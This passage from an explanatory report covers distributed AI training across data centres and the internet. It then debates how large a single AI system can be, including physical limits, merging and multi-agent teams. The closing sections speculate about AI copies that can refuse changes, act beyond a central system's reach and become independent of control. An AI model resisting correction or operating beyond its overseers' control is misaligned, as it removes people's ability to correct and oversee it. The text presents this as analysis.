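Sites can instead use pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds only some of the model's layers. Epoch AI notes that the square-cube law helps here, as Ryabinin and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If each token is represented by $w$ numbers, the traffic between two sites grows as $w$, while the arithmetic inside each layer grows as $w^2$. Doubling $w$ therefore doubles the arithmetic done for each number sent. The traffic is still heavy. In the trillion-parameter example, with 10,000 numbers per token, each boundary between sites would carry about 10 terabits per step, about a third of what each site sends under data parallelism.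 The company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the traffic up to 100-fold.

Prime Intellect also distributed reinforcement learning across machines connected over the internet. Its INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts at the training tasks did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

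### The 2026 experiments

The most extensive test so far comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets sites train without all finishing each round together. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously. At every step, a central program collects one of 24 fragments of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines the changes and sends back the result. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

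They trained models of three sizes on the same number of tokens by ordinary training and with eight learners, and compared average scores on seven tests of text and seven of images:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, eight learners | Images, ordinary | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
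| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the two methods match. On text, this is fair for the two larger models. On images, the eight learners scored lower at every size, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. These tests are also too coarse to rule out the loss that Epoch AI calculated. With ordinary training, giving the 2-billion-parameter model ten times as many tokens raised its text score by 6.7 points, so losing a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by only about 1.2 points.

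The new method gave better results with longer training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text with eight learners and 70.1 without them, and the image scores were almost equal. The 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, scored slightly higher on both text and images with eight learners than with ordinary training.

Other researchers have had less success. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that their version of DiLoCo trained worse models than ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the standard exchange as still needing a lot of bandwidth and coping badly with slow or failed workers. It proposes letting the sites agree only approximately, and tests this on models of up to a billion parameters.

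The number of sites also matters. Google's team found that this is partly because different learners make changes that are almost at right angles to one another, so the changes partly cancel when averaged. The average of eight such changes of equal length is about 35% as long as each one, and the average of 16 is about 25% as long. The team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which helped considerably with 16 learners. Even so, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 on images with 16 learners, compared with 37.6 with eight.

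For a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight sites with one-second steps, the team calculates that keeping the chips busy 95% of the time requires 198 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 0.84 with the new method. Most of this 240-fold reduction comes from sending a twenty-fourth of the model at each step, using 4 bits per value instead of 16, and allowing two steps for each transfer. The same settings would cut traffic in the trillion-parameter example from 2 terabits per second per site to about 21 gigabits.

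The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four regions of the US. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre. According to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the bandwidth between regions was 2 to 5 gigabits per second and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. But the research paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve far more bandwidth in advance.

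### What companies have done in production

Much less public evidence is available about the largest commercial models. Several companies appear to have trained models in more than one data centre, but they have published little about the distances between sites, the traffic or the loss of efficiency.

SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest first-generation Gemini model, across several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that nobody outside Google knows how many sites it used or how far apart they were. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several nearby buildings. Buildings that close together have almost none of the delay of a cross-country network.

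OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to *multicluster training*. The clusters may have been close together, and the same page quotes an OpenAI paper saying that machines working on one large synchronous job are located together.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building the links. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are a little over 1,000 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 5 milliseconds to get from one to the other. Guthrie says that the company's network lets customers use data centres in several regions as "one giant AI supercomputer". Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, and he takes this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI know how to train across data centres. Guthrie and Patel are describing capability here, and neither names a finished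 model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across distant sites.

SemiAnalysis also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are carrying out plans to train across several campuses. There is even less public evidence of low-communication training being used in production. Google describes it as one of several approaches it is exploring.

### How far the experiments are from the frontier

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The compute figures for the two Google experiments below assume 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and the other two figures come from Epoch AI.

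| Run | Parameters | Computing (FLOP) | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the 2023 DiLoCo experiments | 400 million | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | 700,000 |
| Longest 5-billion-parameter runs in the 2026 Google experiments | 5 billion | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | 17,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 8,000 |
| Upper end of internet runs by December 2025 | up to 40 billion | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 800 |

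A single large site could repeat any of these runs quickly. Epoch AI estimates the useful training speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second. At that speed, training INTELLECT-1 would take 200 seconds. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the site could train 23 models the size of GPT-4 each month.

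The computation used in internet runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because the organisers would have to gather too many chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

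A company that owns its sites can choose between ordinary training and DiLoCo. Ordinary training needs a fibre network between the sites, but the network costs far less than the computing DiLoCo might waste. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the network costs $410 million, and the buildings and racks cost about $240 billion. If DiLoCo did need 1.5 times as much computing, a third of that $240 billion, or $80 billion, would be wasted.

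Chip failures may give such a company a better reason to use DiLoCo. If each chip broke down once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated such a cluster and found that ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that drops failed chips and carries on. DiLoCo with eight separate learners did useful work 88% of the time. Google's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for ordinary training without that software.

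The real experiments used thousands of chips rather than a million, and Google's team chose the simulation's failure rate arbitrarily. The team has also not tested as many learners as the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design, and the quality of Google's 2-billion-parameter model had already declined at 16 learners.

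## Arguments about how large a single AI system can be

When sites train a model with DiLoCo, their copies of it differ slightly for most of each round, so whether the sites form a single AI system during that time depends on what "single" means. People who disagree about how large a single AI can grow often mean different things by the word, and how much communication the system needs depends on the meaning.

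### Four meanings of "single"

In the strictest sense, a system is single if all its parts carry out one computation in step, each waiting for results from the others. Chips that share one model's matrices work this way. If a signal has to cross the whole system in every cycle of $t$ seconds, the radius can be at most $tc/2$, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. A system with a cycle of one nanosecond could have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, and one the size of the Earth could complete at most about 25 cycles a second.

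In a looser sense, a system is single if all its copies use one set of parameters (often called weights). The copies can run independently and need to communicate only when the parameters change. Sending a trillion one-byte parameters to another site once a month takes an average of 3 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can carry. A site that receives them a day late runs the old version for another day.

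A group of copies can also act as one AI agent with a shared memory. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Suppose 1,000 copies work on one project, and each writes 50 tokens a second and can read everything the others write. At about 17 bits per token, their combined output is less than 1 megabit per second, which the network can easily carry. But each copy would have to read 50,000 tokens a second, and a model that can hold at most a million tokens at once would reach that limit in 20 seconds. The copies therefore have to read summaries or look up only what they need, and either way they miss some of what the others write.

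Finally, many copies might count as a single system because they share the same goals. The forum post *babbling on singleton governance 1* defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Copies with the same fixed goals could cooperate with very few messages if each could predict what the others would do. They would still need to share new information, divide up tasks and check that no copy's goals had changed.

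| Meaning of "single" | What the parts send | Traffic in a typical example | Delay they can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computation in step | Partial results, hundreds of times per token | 3 terabits per second for 1,000 users | Microseconds |
| One set of parameters | New parameters after an update | 3 megabits per second | Days |
| One agent with shared memory | Text and notes | 1 megabit per second for 1,000 copies | Seconds or minutes, depending on the task |
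| One set of goals | News, plans and checks | Very little | Hours or longer |

### How far apart the parts of one model can be

The figure of 3 terabits per second comes from an example that also gives a maximum distance. In the example, a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange data four times in each layer, twice to combine partial results and twice to send a token to an expert and back. Real models differ, but the calculation has the same steps.

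1. Each token needs 400 exchanges, one after another.
2. At 50 tokens a second, each token has 20 milliseconds.
3. Each exchange can therefore take at most 50 microseconds.
4. A signal travels about 10 kilometres through fibre in that time, so the chips can be at most 10 kilometres apart.

Pipeline parallelism relaxes this limit a great deal. If ten sites hold ten layers each, the frequent exchanges stay inside a site, and data travels between sites only ten times per token, including the trip that returns the finished token to the first site. Each trip can take 2 milliseconds, enough time to cross 400 kilometres of fibre. The ten sites could therefore lie anywhere in a region 400 kilometres wide. A ring of sites with 400 kilometres between neighbours could be about 1,300 kilometres across.

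The example assumes that the chips spend no time computing. If computing takes half of each token's 20 milliseconds, both distances halve. They halve again if each exchange needs a request and a reply. The equipment also adds delay. At the 9 microseconds per step that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated, 400 exchanges take 3.6 milliseconds. The model could therefore write at most about 280 tokens a second for one user, even if all its chips were side by side.

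Bandwidth also matters once the model serves many people. If each exchange carries 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second generate 8 gigabits per second at each of the 400 exchanges, or 3.2 terabits per second in total. With ten stages, each link between sites carries 8 gigabits per second. The chips can work on other users' tokens while one user's token is in transit.

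Companies have little reason to spread a copy this widely today. Leading developers publish little about how they arrange the chips that serve their largest models. But one Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold 10 trillion one-byte parameters and leave half the memory for users' conversations. A company can therefore keep a whole copy within a few metres and put further copies near its customers. A site with 400,000 Rubin GPUs, which needs about a gigawatt, would have enough GPU memory for a model 10,000 times larger.

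### Whether a large mind has to break up

The argument that physical limits would split a large mind into separate parts depends on how fast the mind thinks. The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that a human-like mind running in a computer at normal human speed could extend over up to 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, without signal delays slowing it down.

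A faster mind would have to be smaller. At 1,000 times human speed the size limit is 30 kilometres, and at a million times human speed it is 30 metres. A larger mind would have to think more slowly or let its parts act before receiving signals from one another.

Wiring also takes up a larger share of a larger mind. Sandberg describes an imaginary computer called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in one picosecond clock tick. Each has about 100 links to others, and 1% of these links go to distant parts of the ball.

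The number of processors a ball can hold grows as the cube of its radius. The number of long links grows at the same rate, and each link lengthens in proportion to the radius, so the total volume of the links grows as the fourth power. In Zeus, the links take up 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The processors would form a shell 1,350 metres thick around a core of optical cable.

Sandberg conjectures that a mind much larger than a human's could stay united if it had a hierarchy with more levels than the brain has, with the highest levels running very slowly. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. People experience their minds as whole despite this division, even after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

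This conjecture goes far beyond the evidence. Signal delays in the brain are at most about ten times as long as a neuron's firing cycle, whereas a signal takes about 30 billion ticks to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface. If each level ran ten times slower than the one below, the hierarchy would need about ten levels, and nobody knows whether a mind can work that way.

Slowing a computer to reduce its heat allows a larger but less unified machine. Sandberg's later post considers reversible hardware that cools only by radiating from its surface. Running it at 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre 1,000-fold and raises the largest possible radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The region that can stay synchronized becomes only about 32 times wider, because its width is inversely proportional to speed. The largest slow machine therefore contains about 32,000 times as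 many separate regions as the largest fast one.

Animal brains are sometimes offered as evidence of a size limit. A sperm whale could easily feed a huge brain, yet its brain weighs about 8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as a human's, in a body hundreds of times heavier. Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, and this delay may have cancelled the benefit of extra size, but whales may also have had little use for a larger brain. Even if delay did stop brains from growing, the limit for a computer would be very different, because nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second at most, far slower than signals in a computer.

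### Many copies or one faster mind

Another obstacle to one very large, fast mind is that current chips can run many copies of a model much more easily than they can run one copy quickly. Suppose a human-level model needs 100 trillion parameters, roughly one for each connection in a human brain. At one byte each, they fill the memory of about 350 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read all its memory, so the model can write at most 67 tokens a second. In those 15 milliseconds, the GPU can do enough arithmetic for about 450 tokens. The owner can therefore run hundreds of copies of the model for little more than the cost of one.

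Adding chips makes the single copy faster, because each chip then has fewer parameters to read. But the 3.6 milliseconds of exchanges per token remain:

| GPUs running one copy | Reading memory | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 15 ms | 3.6 ms | 54 |
| 3,500 | 1.5 ms | 3.6 ms | 196 |
| 35,000 | 0.15 ms | 3.6 ms | 267 |

Running one copy of an AI system on a hundred times as many GPUs makes it five times as fast. Using those GPUs to run separate copies would get a hundred times as much work done.

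This pattern depends on the hardware. Chips that keep memory next to the arithmetic circuits can run one copy much faster, as the Cerebras wafer does for models small enough to fit. People who expect copies to come first often predict that chip designs will move toward this layout, since customers would pay more for a mind that thinks 100 times faster. The figure of 100 trillion parameters is also a guess. If a human-level model needs far fewer, as it might, one copy could run quickly on much less hardware.

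Counting copies may also understate what they can do together. A hundred trained engineers and a hundred schoolchildren use about the same energy, but only the engineers could design a rocket. If a model has learned from far more experience than any person has, its copies could be more like the engineers. A developer could also update all the copies with what one of them learns.

Whether a single larger mind would do better depends on the work. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd shows that dividing a fixed amount of energy among more logic gates leaves the maximum number of operations per second unchanged, because each gate runs proportionally slower. Spread-out computers suit work that can be done in parallel, while compact ones suit work in which each step needs the result of the previous one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a mind's thinking can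 be done in parallel.

### The case for merging

AIs may be able to share much more information than people can. *Mindmeld*, an online post, argues that communication bandwidth and copying accuracy determine whether cells, companies or empires stay separate or merge into something larger. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second in any language. A good optical fibre carries 10 terabits per second, about 260 billion times as much.

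The post concedes that this comparison is probably a wild overestimate for AIs. It suggests that an AI might process only megabits of information per second, and that one model may not be able to use another's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. A few megabits per second is plausible. A model that passes on 10,000 16-bit numbers for each token and writes 50 tokens a second would send 8 megabits per second, which is still 200,000 times the rate of speech.

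A person has to carry every mental ability in one brain, but an AI could load a skill when it needs one, as a program loads a library. It could also copy itself for a task and later absorb what the copy has learned. Such a system might resemble a body, whose liver cells and neurons are more specialised than any bacterium but cannot live alone.

Strong competition would push AIs towards merging if greater intelligence outweighed every other advantage and a single mind could reproduce within itself whatever separate minds offer, but both conditions are doubtful. For example, a cleverer rival can copy a president's methods without getting the president's office. Separate minds may also explore ideas that one mind would never try, and a large mind might have to give its parts real independence to get the same benefit.

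Distance inside the solar system may not prevent AI systems from merging. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, while the empires of the age of sail held together despite delays of months. But this comparison depends on how fast the systems think. To a mind 1,000 times faster than a human one, four hours would seem like nearly six months, about as long as a slow voyage. To a mind a million times faster, it would seem like nearly five centuries.

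The delays are shorter closer to the Sun, but they still matter for fast minds. Sandberg describes a swarm of computers orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance, with an average delay of 11 minutes between distant parts. A mind a million times faster than ours would experience that as 21 years.

Sailing empires also coped by giving distant governors considerable freedom. Under the argument for merging, a mind spread over long distances would similarly have to create local agents that could act without waiting for instructions. These agents would count as parts of the larger mind as long as it controlled them.

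### What is lost when agents divide the work

Teams of AI agents provide some evidence about what happens when a mind's work is split up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that agents in a team can work at the same time, check one another's results and carry on if one fails. It also claims that groups can reach solutions that no single member could.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same amount of computing. The results depended heavily on the task:

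| Task | Team design | Performance relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A coordinator assigns work and checks it | 80.8% higher |
| Browsing the web | Agents exchange messages directly | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | All the team designs tested | 39% to 70% lower |

A financial analysis can be split into questions that agents answer separately, but in planning each step constrains the next, so an agent that sees only part of the plan makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues call the cause of these mistakes a "coordination tax", because agents have to fit everything they know into short messages. They also measured how mistakes spread, and found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked alone and the system pooled their results without checking them, but 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results first.

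Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This suggests that better models may need teams less, at least on tasks of the same difficulty. A formula based on these findings picked the best design for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. They also gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member had less to use. In practice, a company that needs results quickly might pay more for a team that finishes sooner.

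Many other studies compare a team with a single answer from one model, which is an unfair test because the team does much more computing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to correct for this. The team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat several independent answers from one model, combined by a method such as a majority vote. Across the studies, teams were on average about 4 percentage points less accurate than such baselines or single agents with matched budgets. In one of the nine, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without debate 74.7%.

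Debate is also expensive, because every agent reads what every other agent has written. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the cost in tokens equals that of

$$KT + r(T-1)K(K-1)$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of the tokens in one call that belong to the answer rather than the prompt. If $r$ is a half, a two-round debate among 5 agents costs as much as 20 answers, and one among 50 agents costs as much as 1,325. The reading grows roughly as the square of the number of agents, much faster than the traffic across a surface does. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency does not change in a straight line as teams grow, and proposes limiting the overhead by giving the team a fixed structure.

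Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information about the answer if all the agents start with the same evidence. Messages can still help in other ways, because a model that thinks for longer may make better use of the evidence it already has. If the evidence is split among the agents, messages may be essential. For example, three agents might each hold a random 0 or 1 and have to say whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two of these values give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

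Agents sometimes fail to combine evidence that is split among them. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a debating team whose members held different clues did better than a set of independent answers that used fewer resources. But it did worse than random guessing among the four options and a control team that received messages with mismatched content.

Agents may also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 20% chance of abandoning it. The share of right answers then moves towards

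$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 60\%$$

whatever it was at the start. A group that starts at 40% improves to 50% after one round, while a group that starts at 70% falls to 65%. This might be one reason why strong agents gain so little from teamwork.

Single agents make more mistakes as the text they have to keep in view gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs this against the information lost when one agent hands over to another. It describes Tran and Kiela's argument that a single agent uses information more efficiently for the same amount of reasoning, since a summary can't contain more information than the record it summarises. But an agent may fail to use everything in a long record.

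A made-up example shows how the balance can change. Suppose one agent's chance of a fatal mistake is 0.1% at the first step, rising by 0.1 percentage points with each step. If a fresh agent takes over every five steps, the chance starts again at 0.1%, but each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential.

| Steps in the task | One agent succeeds | Team of five-step agents succeeds |
|---|---|---|
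| 10 | 95% | 92% |
| 20 | 81% | 81% |
| 40 | 44% | 62% |

In this model, dividing the work helps only on tasks above a certain length, which depends entirely on the two error rates. Both rates were measured on a ledger-reconciliation task and used to predict that length.

These experiments bear only indirectly on a merged mind. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second sends about 850 bits per second, a ten-thousandth of the 8 megabits per second it would send if it shared its activations. Agents that shared activations might lose much less at each handover. The losses in these experiments come from what the messages leave out and how agents use them, not from a shortage of bandwidth between machines.

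### Whether copies with the same goals are one system

Two copies of a model can have identical parameters but different goals. If one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller, each will try to get a better price at the other's expense. Whether they count as one system or two depends on whether systems are distinguished by their parameters or their goals. Copies can also end up with different parameters if they keep learning from different experiences.

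Control is another possible test of whether a copy is part of the larger system. A copy that the larger system can inspect, correct and overwrite at any time is part of it, much as a cell is part of a body. A copy that can refuse changes has some independence, even if it usually cooperates. The larger system might treat such a copy as a malfunction, like a cancer.

Distance weakens a system's control over its copies even if their goals stay the same. A copy four light-hours away could act for eight hours before the original system's response to its first action arrived. In the extreme case, the expansion of the universe would carry some copies so far apart that they could never exchange another signal. They could still share the same goals, but only if the original system had copied those goals accurately and later learning had not changed them.
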